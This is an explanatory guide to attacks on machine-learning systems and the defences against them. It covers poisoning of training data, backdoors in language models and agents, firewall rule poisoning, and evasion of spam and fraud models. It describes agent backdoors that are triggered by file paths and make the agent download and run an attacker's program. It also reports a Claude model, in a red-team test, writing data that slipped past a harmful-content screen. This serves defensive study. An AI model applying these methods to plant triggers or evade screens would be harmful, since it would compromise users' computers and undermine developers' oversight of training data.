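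This probably happened because every 0 to 4 in the first training set had both a patch and the label 7, so either the shape or the patch could explain the label. The clean images ruled out the shape. Clarke and colleagues saw similar effects in language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but also found that an attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. A team that tests a supplier's data by training on it alone could miss a backdoor that appears once the team adds its own data.

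### Getting documents in

Anthropic noted two limits when it announced the 250-document result. Producing gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour, and earlier work had found it harder to implant more dangerous ones, such as writing vulnerable code. The company also argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any data into the training set, since someone who could guarantee a place for one web page could simply make the page longer.

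Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard that is for somebody who posts comments on other people's websites. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced some of the comments in their copies with poisoned text and ran the pages through a published set of tools for preparing training data. The text survived extraction from the page in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

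0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Only a little over 6,000 of them would have comments, so the attacker would need to post far fewer than 190,000 messages. Software could do this, though Graf and colleagues acknowledge that sites may have defences against bots that a stored page doesn't show. Their estimate also depends on one developer's filters. When they had a language model rewrite the pages, as some developers do before training, the gibberish poison disappeared, but about two-thirds of the false claims they had planted survived.

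### Whether a backdoor survives later training

The 250-document study measured models right after pre-training. Developers then fine-tune the model and usually train it further with rewards for good answers, and either step might remove the backdoor. An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, found that three of four attacks measurably survived fine-tuning when 0.1% of the pre-training data was poisoned. The attack that makes a model produce gibberish survived at 0.001%.

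Three papers from 2026 add evidence about other behaviours. Graf and colleagues tried to make models prefer one company to another, such as Boeing to Airbus. Hu, Hu and colleagues, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour in models that operate a computer through text commands. When the trigger appeared, the model would issue a command to download and run the attacker's program. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* followed an existing backdoor through clean fine-tuning and reward-based training.

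| Attack | Model size | Poisoned data | Result after clean later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for a company (Graf and colleagues) | 1.3 billion | 0.1% of pre-training tokens | Preference 2.6 points above normal, down from 19.0 |
| Command, triggered by an ordinary file path (Hu and colleagues) | 4 billion | 0.1% of pre-training tokens | Worked on 92.7% of prompts |
| Command, triggered by a rare string (Hu and colleagues) | 4 billion | 0.1% of pre-training tokens | Worked on 10.5% of prompts |
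| Command, triggered by a rare string (Hu and colleagues, one run) | 4 billion | 2,500 documents | Worked on 1.4% of prompts |
| Backdoor already in the model (*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*) | 7 billion | Not comparable | Worked in 44% of tests, down from 100% |

Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. This measure favours the attacker, but a popular agent would encounter the trigger many times. Their most worrying trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on the computers of people who work with that company. An attacker who used such a trigger would not need to query the model. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary technical prose worked far better than imitation transcripts of conversations with an agent, which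 had a success rate of only 3.2% with the same trigger.

The two pre-training studies found opposite effects of model size. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept less of the planted preference after fine-tuning. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept more of the backdoor, and its success rate with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. The kind of behaviour planted may explain the difference. Later training includes many ordinary questions and answers that could dilute a general preference, but it is unlikely to include examples that contradict a rule about a particular trigger.

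The evidence supports 250 documents as an estimate for planting a simple behaviour in a freshly pre-trained model. Neither study shows that 250 can plant a dangerous behaviour that lasts. The 92.7% result used about 500,000 documents, and with 2,500 the rare-string attack nearly disappeared. An attacker probably needs many more than 250 to make a finished agent take a harmful action, but nobody has published a reliable number. All of these models are much smaller than the largest ones in commercial use.

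### Firewall rules learned from live traffic

An attacker may need only a handful of examples to poison a system that learns what is normal from whatever input it receives. *WAPP* (2026), by researchers at the Egyptian security company Cyshield and Coventry University's branch in Egypt, studies one such system, a web application firewall, which checks requests before they reach a website. These firewalls usually look for known attacks, but some instead learn what legitimate input looks like in each field of a form and block everything else. For example, a username field might accept letters and digits but reject the quotation marks and brackets common in attacks.

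An attacker could poison the training data by sending requests during the learning period. The researchers trained rules for the username field of a practice website on 990 legitimate requests plus a varying number of malicious ones. They assumed that the malicious requests had passed the site's ordinary firewall, since a blocked request would never reach the training data. They tested the learned rules with ten attacks.

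| Malicious share of training requests | Approximate number | Test attacks that got through |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | None |
| 0.2% | 2 | 17% on average |
| 0.5% | 5 | 50% on average |
| 1% | 10 | All |

On the researchers' scale, the rule is "Degraded" at 0.2% and "Broken" at 0.5%. Each poisoned character that the rule learns to accept allows more attacks, so a few requests are enough to weaken it. Because the rule became more permissive, it still accepted all the legitimate usernames in the test, so the operator had no obvious sign of trouble.

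A free-text comment field was already "Broken" without poisoning. Three of the ten attacks got through, because real comments use the same punctuation as attacks.

The researchers also built a defence that learns only from requests with enough supporting evidence, such as similar requests from many internet addresses over at least 12 hours. It also accepts only special characters that appear in at least 90% of the values seen. With this defence, no test attack got through either field, even when 10% of the training requests were malicious. But the resulting rules blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and every legitimate comment, so they were unusable on a real website.

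These tests were small and used practice websites with simulated attackers. A busy site would see far more varied traffic. The low numbers are still plausible for this kind of system, because a single request with a new character can change a rule that accepts every character it has seen.

### Turning the source into an estimate

The estimate starts with the number of poisoned examples that one determined outsider could get into training:

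expected poisoned examples = attempts × chance that an attempt enters the training set

The team then compares that number with how many examples published attacks on similar models needed. If an attacker sends a spam filter 300 messages and the filter trains on half of its incoming mail, about 150 will enter the training set. That is more than the dictionary attack used, so a filter with a mailbox of about 10,000 messages is at high risk. The comparison is rough, and the team should lean towards the higher estimate when the model retrains automatically or when nobody would notice the extra examples.

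| System and data source | What one outsider could add | Closest comparison | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter that retrains weekly on incoming mail | Hundreds of messages | 101 dictionary messages | High |
| Firewall that learns from live traffic | Thousands of requests | About five requests | High |
| The shop's own fraud records | A few dozen paid orders | 20 orders in the simplified example | Moderate, because each order costs money and may identify the buyer |
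| 1,000 fine-tuning examples from a contractor | Ten or more, through one dishonest worker | Ten examples | Moderate, because the attacker needs somebody inside |
| Downloaded language model that only drafts text | Unknown | 250 documents for gibberish | Moderate |
| Downloaded language model that can run commands | Unknown | 2,500 documents for a weak backdoor; about 500,000 for a strong one | High, because one success could compromise a computer |
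| Model trained once on sensor data that outsiders couldn't influence | Nothing | None | Low |

The team can lower its estimate of backdoor risk if outsiders cannot put a trigger into the model's inputs. Outsiders can nearly always do this when the model is an agent that reads web pages or email. Some risk remains even for a closed system, because the attacker may have chosen a trigger that the team's own files already contain.

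## Choosing defences for the training data

A team can act against poisoned data before, during or after training. In guidance on AI supply chains co-signed by agencies from seven other countries, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025, updated March 2026) considers prevention often more effective than detection for data. In the case of the shop's fraud model, somebody who notices ten orders with the same odd gift message before training can delete them in a minute. After training, the team would have to guess the message to discover that the model reacts to it.

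### Provenance records and checksums

Provenance is the recorded origin and handling of a piece of data. For each order, the shop would record who placed it, when it entered the training set, how it got its label and any later changes. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA and partner agencies in the US and abroad, recommends an append-only ledger, where people can add entries but can't alter old ones. Whoever changes the data signs the change digitally. Software verifies the database before each training run, and if the check fails, the team stops the run and audits the data.

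A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing a single pixel or character produces a different fingerprint, so a team that downloads a listed image can compare its hash with the one the curator published and discard the image if they differ. This check stops an attacker who buys an expired domain and swaps the pictures, but it also discards pictures that a legitimate website has only resized.

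Hashes and signatures only show that the data hasn't changed since it was published. They wouldn't expose an order that a fraudster placed and paid for, because it would have a real customer, a correct label and a valid signature. Provenance is more useful after the team has found one bad record, because they can use it to find every other record from the same source.

Web pages change constantly, so there is no original version to compare a crawled page with. The NSA suggests checking whether sites agree instead, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the team would lose anything that only one site publishes. The agency advises publishers of sites like Wikipedia to copy articles in random order or hold new edits for review before releasing a snapshot. A team that only downloads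 the snapshot can't impose either measure, but it can choose a snapshot that a trusted party has checked and keep its own copy for later investigation. The NSA advises against using web-crawled data if an organisation lacks the resources to check it.

### Limits on each contributor

Most known poisoning incidents involve systems that kept learning from the public. Besides Tay, NIST's 2025 taxonomy describes campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. It also describes a case in which somebody submitted many similar ransomware samples to the VirusTotal malware service so that it would misclassify that ransomware. All these attackers created their examples after the system's release and relied on it to keep updating.

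A cap on how many training examples each person can contribute makes such an attack more expensive:

poisoned examples ≤ identities × examples allowed per identity

The attacker who wants the shop to accept orders to the parcel-forwarding warehouse needs 20 honest orders in the training set. If the model learns from at most two orders per customer, the attacker has to pose convincingly as ten customers with ten payment cards. Honest customers can still order as often as they like, although the model learns less about those who order most. A cap per email address would do little to protect a spam filter, because addresses are free. A cap per sending domain or network is harder to get around.

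Delaying training on new labels also helps. A mail provider could hold "not spam" clicks for two weeks, discard those from accounts it has since closed for abuse, and train on the rest. The filter would learn from honest corrections two weeks late, so the provider might train on its own staff's labels immediately.

### Filtering and rejection on negative impact

Many filters remove training examples that look unusual. Marshall and colleagues recommend measuring the training data every day and raising an alert when its distribution shifts. According to NIST, filtering works best when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data. NIST also says that it is less effective against stealthy attacks.

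The NSA's rule of thumb for interpreting alerts is that slow changes are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. But if an attacker placed 20 orders over three months, the change would look like drift, so the rule is better for deciding what to investigate first than for deciding that data is safe.

Another kind of filter measures what each example does to the model. Nelson and colleagues proposed it for SpamBayes under the name "reject on negative impact", or RONI (NIST expands the acronym as "Region of Non-Interest"). The team needs a small trusted training set T and a separate trusted test set V. For each new example z, it trains the model twice and calculates

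impact(z) = correct answers on V after training on T and z − correct answers on V after training on T alone

Suppose a spam filter trained on T correctly labels 190 of 200 trusted messages. When one dictionary message is added to T, the filter labels only 178 correctly. The message's impact is −12, so a team that rejects anything below −3 would discard it.

The ten orders with the message "Happy birthday, Aunt Maud" would pass. No order in V contains those words, so the model gives the same answers on V whether or not it has learned the backdoor, and the impact is zero. Adding an order with the trigger to V would expose the attack, but the team doesn't know the trigger. The attack that hides a competitor's bid also passes, because the bid hasn't arrived yet and can't be in V.

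RONI can also miss poison that works only in quantity. Of the shop's 100 past orders to the warehouse, 60 were fraudulent. Adding one honest order lowers the fraudulent share from 60% to 59.4%, so the model still blocks new orders, and each of the attacker's 20 orders passes when tested alone. Adding all 20 as a batch lowers the share to 50% and changes the model's decision. But if V has only ten orders to the warehouse, six of them fraudulent, the number of correct answers falls from six to four, which the team might attribute to chance.

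Testing examples one at a time requires a new training run for each, which is practical for a filter that counts words but not for a large neural network.

### Data that passes the screen

Developers of language models can have another model read the training data and flag harmful content. Anthropic tested such a screen, similar to one it uses, against a Claude model told to get past it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude, given enough attempts, wrote training data that passed the screen and still misaligned a small research model, meaning that the model learned harmful behaviour.

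The test was deliberately one-sided because Claude could practise against the screen. Anthropic also uses the screen alongside other defences. An outsider who posts a document on the web doesn't normally learn whether a developer's filter accepted it. A team should keep it that way, because a contributor who is told immediately whether each submission was accepted has query access to the filter.

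Some harmful data may contain nothing that screening could detect. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Anthropic described how a model trained on number sequences from another model that preferred owls came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour could be passed on in the same way. The effect occurred only when both models had the same base model. A team that trains on generated text should therefore record which model produced it and which base that model came from, even if every line looks harmless.

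### Training that tolerates some bad data

A trimmed loss leaves the examples with the largest losses out of the sum that training minimises. If 98 of 100 similar orders are labelled "fraud" and two are labelled "not fraud", those two will have large losses and can be left out. Their labels might have been flipped, or the orders might come from unusual but honest customers, whose orders the model will then misclassify more often.

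Trimming the training examples with the highest loss doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. The ten birthday orders all have the same label, so once the model has learned to link the message with "not fraud", their losses are small and trimming keeps them.

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model, usually by adding noise during training. It was designed to protect personal data, but it also limits the effect of poisoned records. NIST warns that the technique may lower accuracy. It also cites an impossibility result for defences against attacks on a whole subgroup of cases, which is the kind of attack the warehouse orders represent.

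When only a few examples are poisoned, the NSA also suggests adding clean data to outnumber them. This can work against label flipping, but it is poor advice against backdoors. The agency published this suggestion in May 2025, before the 250-document study and Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

### A guarantee from 50 votes

A certified defence comes with a proof that a given number of poisoned examples can't change a particular answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gets such a proof by splitting the training data.

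A team that wants 50 models can calculate a hash of each training example, divide it by 50 and use the remainder, from 0 to 49, to assign the example to a group. An example's group depends only on its own contents, so adding another example never moves it. The team trains one model on each group. When a new input arrives, all 50 models vote.

If 38 models vote "fraud" and 12 vote "not fraud", an inserted example can change at most one vote from "fraud" to "not fraud", because it reaches only one model.

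| Examples inserted | Worst possible vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 to 12 | Fraud |
| 6 | 32 to 18 | Fraud |
| 12 | 26 to 24 | Fraud |
| 13 | 25 to 25 | A tie |

Twelve insertions therefore can't change the answer, however cleverly the attacker designs them. A thirteenth could produce a tie, but the answer stays the same if the team's rule is to count ties as "fraud". Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and inserts another, possibly in a different group. The guarantee therefore covers only six alterations.

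The proof also applies when the training data already contains inserted examples. If a team sees a vote of 38 to 12 and is confident that its data contains at most 12 inserted examples, it can conclude that clean data would have given the same answer. This guarantee also covers inputs with a trigger, but the clean model's answer could still be wrong.

Twelve is far fewer than the 101 messages in the dictionary attack or the 250 documents in the language-model study. Even if all 50 models agree, their vote can tolerate at most 25 insertions. Withstanding 250 insertions would require at least 500 models, all in agreement, and splitting a training set of 50,000 examples among them would leave each with about 100.

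The guarantees in Levine and Feizi's results depend heavily on the task. The table gives the number of changes to the training data the method could guarantee against for at least half of the test images.

| Task | Images inserted or removed | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Over 500 | Over 600 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |
| Small photographs in ten classes | 9 | Over 300 |

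The figures in the label column are higher because they come from a variant that trains every model on all the images and divides only the labels between models. On digits, that variant was a little over 93% accurate, while ordinary classifiers exceed 99% on the same images. The team would be accepting several extra errors in every hundred answers to protect against an attack that may never happen.

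There may be a limit to how much poisoned data any defence can tolerate. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes that if a model needs n clean examples to be accurate, a training set of N examples can tolerate only N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. For 50,000 examples and a model that needs 1,000, that is on the order of 50. Researchers have proved the conjecture in several cases but not in general. If it holds, the most promising way to tolerate more poison is to use a model that needs fewer clean examples to be accurate.

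Training several models can take less time than training one full-sized model if each is narrower. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, made each model narrower as the number of models grew. On 1.28 million images, training 16 models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized model. The 16 models were slower to use, taking 78 seconds to classify 50,000 images, compared with 14 seconds for the single model. Sixteen full-sized models would need 16 times the computation of one for every answer.

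The guarantee is also pessimistic because it assumes that one bad example can control a whole model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) examines how many changed labels each model can withstand. This gives stronger guarantees with far fewer models, but only for very wide networks and attacks on labels.

Voting can help even where no guarantee applies. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested it on a small language model with 10% of the preference data altered. Preference data teaches a model which answers people like. The attack tried to make the model mention a chosen subject. When that subject was Starbucks, the attack succeeded 37.1% of the time against a single model and 3.0% against 20 models that voted on each token. Running 20 models for every token is a lot of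 computation for a chatbot, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that such methods may not be practical in lower-risk situations. They are easier to justify for a small classifier that makes high-stakes decisions.

### Testing the finished model

Before each release, the team can run the new model on a fixed set of trusted cases and compare its results with the previous version's. This catches indiscriminate poisoning but is less sensitive to a targeted attack. With 2,000 cases and a true accuracy of 95%, the measured accuracy varies by about half a percentage point by chance, which could easily hide a few changed answers.

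Listing the cases on which the old and new models disagree is more informative than comparing two averages. If the shop's new model has started accepting a group of orders that all go to one warehouse, the list will show it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that the comparison is invalid if somebody has also poisoned the reference data, so that data shouldn't come from the same automatic feed as the training data.

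For backdoors, a suitable defence is to search for the trigger. For each possible answer, one method for image classifiers looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that answer for nearly every picture. If a few pixels are enough to make a face-recognition model identify everybody as one employee, while every other identity needs a much larger patch, those pixels are probably a trigger.

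NIST says that most of these methods were developed for image classifiers and fixed patterns. A trigger that depends on the meaning of a sentence, or changes with the input, is much harder to reconstruct. Another approach trains a separate classifier to recognise backdoored models, but this requires thousands of example models. No method can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. For example, a model might trust customers who write birthday messages to their aunts because an attacker planted that pattern, or because those customers may really be honest.

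Methods for finding hidden behaviour in language models are still at the research stage. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes two projects from spring 2026. AuditBench is a collection of 56 models with implanted behaviours that researchers can use to compare methods. Introspection adapters train a model to report what it learned during fine-tuning.

A team can still test for triggers that are likely to occur in its own work. For an agent that operates a computer, these would include the company's name, its project names and common file paths. A backdoor may work only occasionally, so each trigger needs repeated tests. If the trigger causes the harmful command in 5% of attempts, one test will probably miss it, but 32 tests have an 81% chance of producing it at least once. The tests should run in an isolated environment, where the command can't do any damage.

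### Rollback and retraining

Rollback means replacing a suspect model with an earlier version. It works only if the team has kept that version, knows what data went into it and can tell when the poisoning began. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends a registry of model versions that the organisation has tested and approved. If the team also keeps a ledger of the training data, it can match each version to the records used to train it.

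Suppose a spam filter retrains every Sunday, and in week six its operators discover an attacker's campaign that began in week four. They restore the model from week three, remove the attacker's messages from the later weeks' data and retrain on the rest. Until they finish, users have a filter that hasn't seen the newest spam, but that is usually better than one an attacker has influenced.

Finding the harmful examples can be slow. Poison forensics traces a wrong answer back to the training examples that caused it. NIST treats this as an extra layer for attacks that get past the other defences. If the team can identify the source but not the individual examples, it may have to discard everything from that source.

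Retraining should start from a model that predates the attack. Training the poisoned model further on clean data may not remove the backdoor, as Hu and colleagues found with agents. If the backdoor came with a downloaded model, none of the team's own earlier versions is safe, and the team needs a different base model.

### Defences for each source

The source grades from the worksheet suggest where to spend money first.

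| Source | Defences to start with | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| In-house records that outsiders can't influence | Access control, signed changes and logs | Changes by a dishonest employee with permission |
| Contracted labelling | A record of who labelled what; a second opinion on a random sample | Correctly labelled examples that contain a trigger |
| Customer submissions and user feedback | A cap per contributor, delayed learning, comparison with trusted cases, rollback | Slow attacks from many identities |
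| A public dataset | A fixed version, hash checks, quarantine and testing | Poison that was there when the curator published it |
| The open web | A saved snapshot, filters, agreement between sites | Harmful documents that look ordinary |
| A pre-trained model | Supplier evidence, a safe file format, tests for likely triggers | A backdoor whose trigger nobody tries |

The random sample of contracted labels can be fairly small if a dishonest worker has changed several labels. Suppose ten of 1,000 labels are wrong. Rechecking 100 examples has about a 65% chance of finding at least one wrong label, and rechecking 300 raises that to about 97%. One confirmed false label is enough reason to review the rest of that worker's labels.

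The shop's order records count as customer submissions, so they need the contributor limits. Voting among 50 models would be worth considering only if the shop had enough past orders to train 50 good models and expected only a few of those orders to be poisoned.

For a pre-trained model, the NSA advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that the supplier's system is free from known compromised data. The word "known" makes this a weak assurance, since a supplier that never checked its data could sign honestly. Test results and a description of the filtering are better evidence. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends asking for an AI bill of materials, which lists a system's components and the sources of its training data. It also recommends loading models from file formats that can't execute code, which stops malware in the file but not a backdoor in the weights. If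 the supplier can't say where the data came from, the team should assume that the model may contain a backdoor and not let it run commands unsupervised.

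## Estimating evasion risk from who gains by an error

A fraudster can adjust an order until the shop's model accepts it, even if the training data is clean. To estimate the risk, the team works out how much somebody would gain from a particular error and what it would take for them to cause it.

### Listing the errors

The team first lists each error the model could make. For each one, it asks who profits, who is harmed and whether anyone would pay to make it happen.

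| Error | Who profits | Who is harmed | Would anyone pay to cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's model accepts an order on a stolen card | The fraudster | The shop and the cardholder | Yes, every time it works |
| A malware detector passes a malicious program | Whoever controls the program | The computer's owner | Yes |
| A phishing detector passes a fake bank login page | The phisher | The bank's customers | Yes |
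| A phishing detector blocks a genuine shop's website | A rival, or somebody with a grudge | The shop and its customers | Occasionally |
| The shop's model blocks an honest order | Usually nobody | The customer and the shop | Rarely |
| A photo model files a navy shoe under "black" | Nobody | Shoppers, slightly | No |

Missed detections, such as fraud that a model accepts as legitimate, attract attackers most because the attacker supplies the input, chooses how to disguise it and collects the proceeds.

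Causing a false alarm against someone else is harder, because the attacker has to alter or imitate the victim's input. If a shop's website publishes visitors' comments, a rival could post text and links that make the page look like phishing. Someone with a grudge could place suspicious orders in a neighbour's name until the shop blocks the neighbour's real orders. The team should ask whether outsiders can add anything to other people's inputs.

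Errors like the misfiled shoe still annoy customers, and the team should fix them by making the model more accurate. The team doesn't need to defend against attackers who cause such errors unless the model gets a new use. If the shop later lets outside sellers list shoes and uses the photo model to reject counterfeits, some sellers will want the model to make mistakes.

Some attackers aren't motivated by money. *The economics of spam*, a set of MIT lecture notes, contrasts profit-driven attacks with ideological ones such as political protest, government censorship and Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. When the motive is sabotage or spite, the team can replace the profit with the most the attacker would be willing to spend. A former employee might give up a weekend and $200 to embarrass the shop, and lowering the resale value of stolen goods would not deter them.

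### The gain test

An attack for profit is worth attempting if

p × V > c

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, V is what success is worth to the attacker and c is the cost of an attempt. Suppose a fraudster uses stolen card details to order goods that would resell for $400. Each attempt costs $5, including the card details and the fraudster's time, and 2% of attempts succeed. An attempt is then worth 0.02 × $400 = $8 on average, for a profit of $3. If the shop halves the chance of success to 1%, the attempt is worth only $4 and the fraudster loses $1 each time.

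The shop can make this attack unprofitable without stopping every fraudulent order, by getting the chance of success below c / V, which is 1.25% here.

The chance p covers everything that must go right for the attacker, including fooling the model. The 2% might be the product of a 10% chance that the model accepts the fraudster's order, a 50% chance that the warehouse then ships it without a further check, and a 40% chance that the fraudster collects and sells the goods.

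Development costs and penalties can also change the answer. If a disguise costs $1,500 to develop, a fraudster who makes $3 per attempt needs 500 attempts to earn that back. If one attempt in a thousand leads to a $4,000 penalty, the expected penalty is $4 per attempt, which is more than the $3 profit.

Attackers may be able to buy evasion methods instead of developing their own. In Integrity Institute's *The Hidden Economy of Spam*, a former platform-integrity worker describes joining one of South Asia's largest communities for spammers and finding a market that priced in risk and rewarded innovation. In such a market, one person's trick can be sold cheaply to others, so the team should estimate the cost of buying an attack as well as the cost of developing one.

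### A spammer who counts the cost

The gain test comes from *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), an early theory of evasion that treats spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who loses some utility with each change to a message. The adversary changes a message only if some set of changes would get it past the filter and lose less utility than the adversary gains by getting it through.

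Their filter used naive Bayes, which scores each word much as SpamBayes does and adds up the scores. Suppose a spammer's message is 5 points over the spam threshold. Adding "seminar" would lower the total by 3 points, "meeting" by 2 and "regards" by 1. If the spammer minds each added word equally, the best disguise is to add "seminar" and "meeting".

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The simulated spammer gained 20 units for each message that got through and lost one unit for each word changed, so up to 20 changes were worthwhile. They also built a filter to account for these changes. For each incoming message, it identified the spam messages that the spammer would have changed into that message and counted their probability as evidence of spam.

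| What the spammer did | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the filter that anticipated changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 of 481 | |
| Added words | 481 of 481 | 93 of 481 |
| Replaced words with synonyms | 408 of 481 | 164 of 481 |

The ordinary filter went from missing a fifth of the spam to missing all of it. When the spammer added words, the improved filter recovered nearly everything without blocking any legitimate mail. It was less successful against synonyms.

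These results depend on generous assumptions. The spammer knew the filter completely, the filter's designer knew the spammer's costs, and the spammer didn't expect the filter to adapt. When the researchers let the spammer keep adding words and the filter keep adapting, the two sides didn't reach a stable state. The filter began to treat the innocent words the spammer had been adding as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. The filter then treated those words as innocent again, and the spammer went back to them.

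### Finding a cheap disguise by experiment

Spammers rarely know a filter's scores. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how easily an attacker could disguise a message by sending test messages and seeing which ones the filter blocked.

Lowd and Meek's attacker has an ideal sales pitch, which the filter blocks, and another message that it passes. The attacker lists the words that differ between the two and undoes the differences one at a time, keeping each reversal if the message still passes. The attacker also tries replacing two changes with a single different one. When no step makes the list shorter, the message is close to the original pitch and still gets through. Lowd and Meek proved that, for filters that add up word scores, the final message has at most twice the smallest possible number of changes if every change is equally bad for the attacker.

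The researchers tested the attack on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, a method closely related to logistic regression. The attacker could add words to a message or remove them, choosing from a list of either 23,000 dictionary words or the 1,000 most common words.

| Filter | Words available | Median changes in the final message | Median queries |
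|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 | 34 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 | 12 | 10,000 |

More than half of the disguises were within 17% of the lowest possible cost, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. The procedure failed to start in 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the others, though Lowd and Meek thought a real attacker could usually try again with a different pair of messages.

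The shorter word list needed only about a tenth as many queries and produced slightly worse disguises, which is a worthwhile trade-off for most spammers. If 1,000 test emails cost $1, the naive Bayes attack with common words costs about $25, a negligible expense for a spammer who then sends a million copies. Needing that many queries would be a serious obstacle for a thief who has to get one bank transfer past a fraud model and whose bank freezes the account after a few suspicious attempts.

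### People who adapt within the rules

People who gain from an error aren't always criminals. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, use "gaming" for behaviour that breaks no rules but gives somebody an unintended advantage. In their example, the number of books in a household predicts a child's success at school. If a school used that number for admissions, parents could fill the attic with books nobody reads.

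In their model, the decision-maker publishes a rule, and applicants then change their attributes if they gain more from acceptance than they lose by making the change. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer makes the same calculation, but an applicant and a decision-maker aren't always opponents. For example, a good school and a good student both benefit when the student gets in.

Suppose the school wants families that owned at least 100 books before they heard about the rule. Books cost $5 each and a place is worth $500 to every family. If the school sets the threshold at 100, a family with a single book can buy 99 more for $495, so almost everyone qualifies. The school can anticipate this by setting the threshold at 199. A family with 100 books will spend $495 to reach it, while a family with 99 would have to spend $500 and would gain nothing. The rule now picks out the right families, but many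 of them have to buy up to 99 useless books.

Hardt and colleagues showed how to find nearly optimal rules for cost functions of this simple kind, and proved that the problem can be intractable for more complicated ones. They tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Some changes to a review, such as removing a link to malware, would defeat the spammer's purpose.

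A model that ignores how people adapt to it can do little better than guessing. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reproduced Hardt and colleagues' experimental setting and measured 81% accuracy when nobody adapted and about 54% when people did, in a test where guessing would score 50%. A model that anticipated the changes, with correct assumptions about how hard they were to make, reached about 80%.

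Hardt and colleagues also doubted that keeping a rule secret would solve the problem. For a loan or admissions model, the team should therefore include ordinary applicants in its list of people who gain from an error. It should also distinguish gaming from real improvement. An applicant who pays off a debt to get a loan changes their score but also becomes a safer borrower, so accepting them is not an error.

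### How access changes the cost

An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which changes will help most. The shop's model flags an order as fraud when −2 + x₁ + 2x₂ is above 0, where x₁ is the value in thousands of dollars and x₂ is the distance between the two addresses in thousands of kilometres. A $1,500 order with addresses 1,000 km apart scores 1.5 and is flagged. The fraudster can see from the weights that cutting the distance by 1,000 km lowers the score twice as much as cutting the value by $1,000. With a delivery address 200 km away, the same order scores −0.1 and passes.

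If the nearest available address is 500 km away, the $1,500 order scores 0.5, but two $750 orders score −0.25 each. A later paper also called *Adversarial classification* (2018) gives this kind of switch, from one huge transaction to several smaller ones, as an example of how fraudsters might adapt to a detector.

The gradient lists how strongly the score responds to each feature. In the shop's model it is always (1, 2). In a neural network it changes with the input, so the attacker calculates it, changes the input slightly, and calculates it again. Doing this to the pixels of a photograph can produce an image that looks normal to a person but that the model mislabels. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

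An attacker who doesn't know the model's parameters can send it queries, as Lowd and Meek's attacker does. Each query tests one change, so the attack needs many more attempts but no inside knowledge. Even quite sophisticated attacks can use trial and error instead of gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes to a file at each step and keep the best one.

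In a transfer attack, the attacker builds a stand-in for the target model, called a surrogate, and develops the disguise on that. Models trained for the same task often make similar mistakes, so the disguise may also fool the target, but it often doesn't. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with perfect knowledge. If each attempt costs $5, an attacker who always succeeds profits only if a success is worth more than $5, while one who succeeds a third of the time needs it to be worth more than $15.

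Many attackers simply guess. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that guessing is the most practical attack on network intrusion detectors, which outsiders normally can't query. Features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't adjust them as freely as the pixels of an image.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Where the cost lies |
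|---|---|---|
| Using the parameters | The model file, or a product that can be taken apart | Getting the model |
| Queries | Answers from the model, even if they are only labels | Accounts, time and the risk of being noticed |
| Transfer from a surrogate | Similar data and some idea of how the target works | Building the surrogate, and disguises that fail on the target |
| Guesswork | Experience of what detectors look for | Failed attempts |

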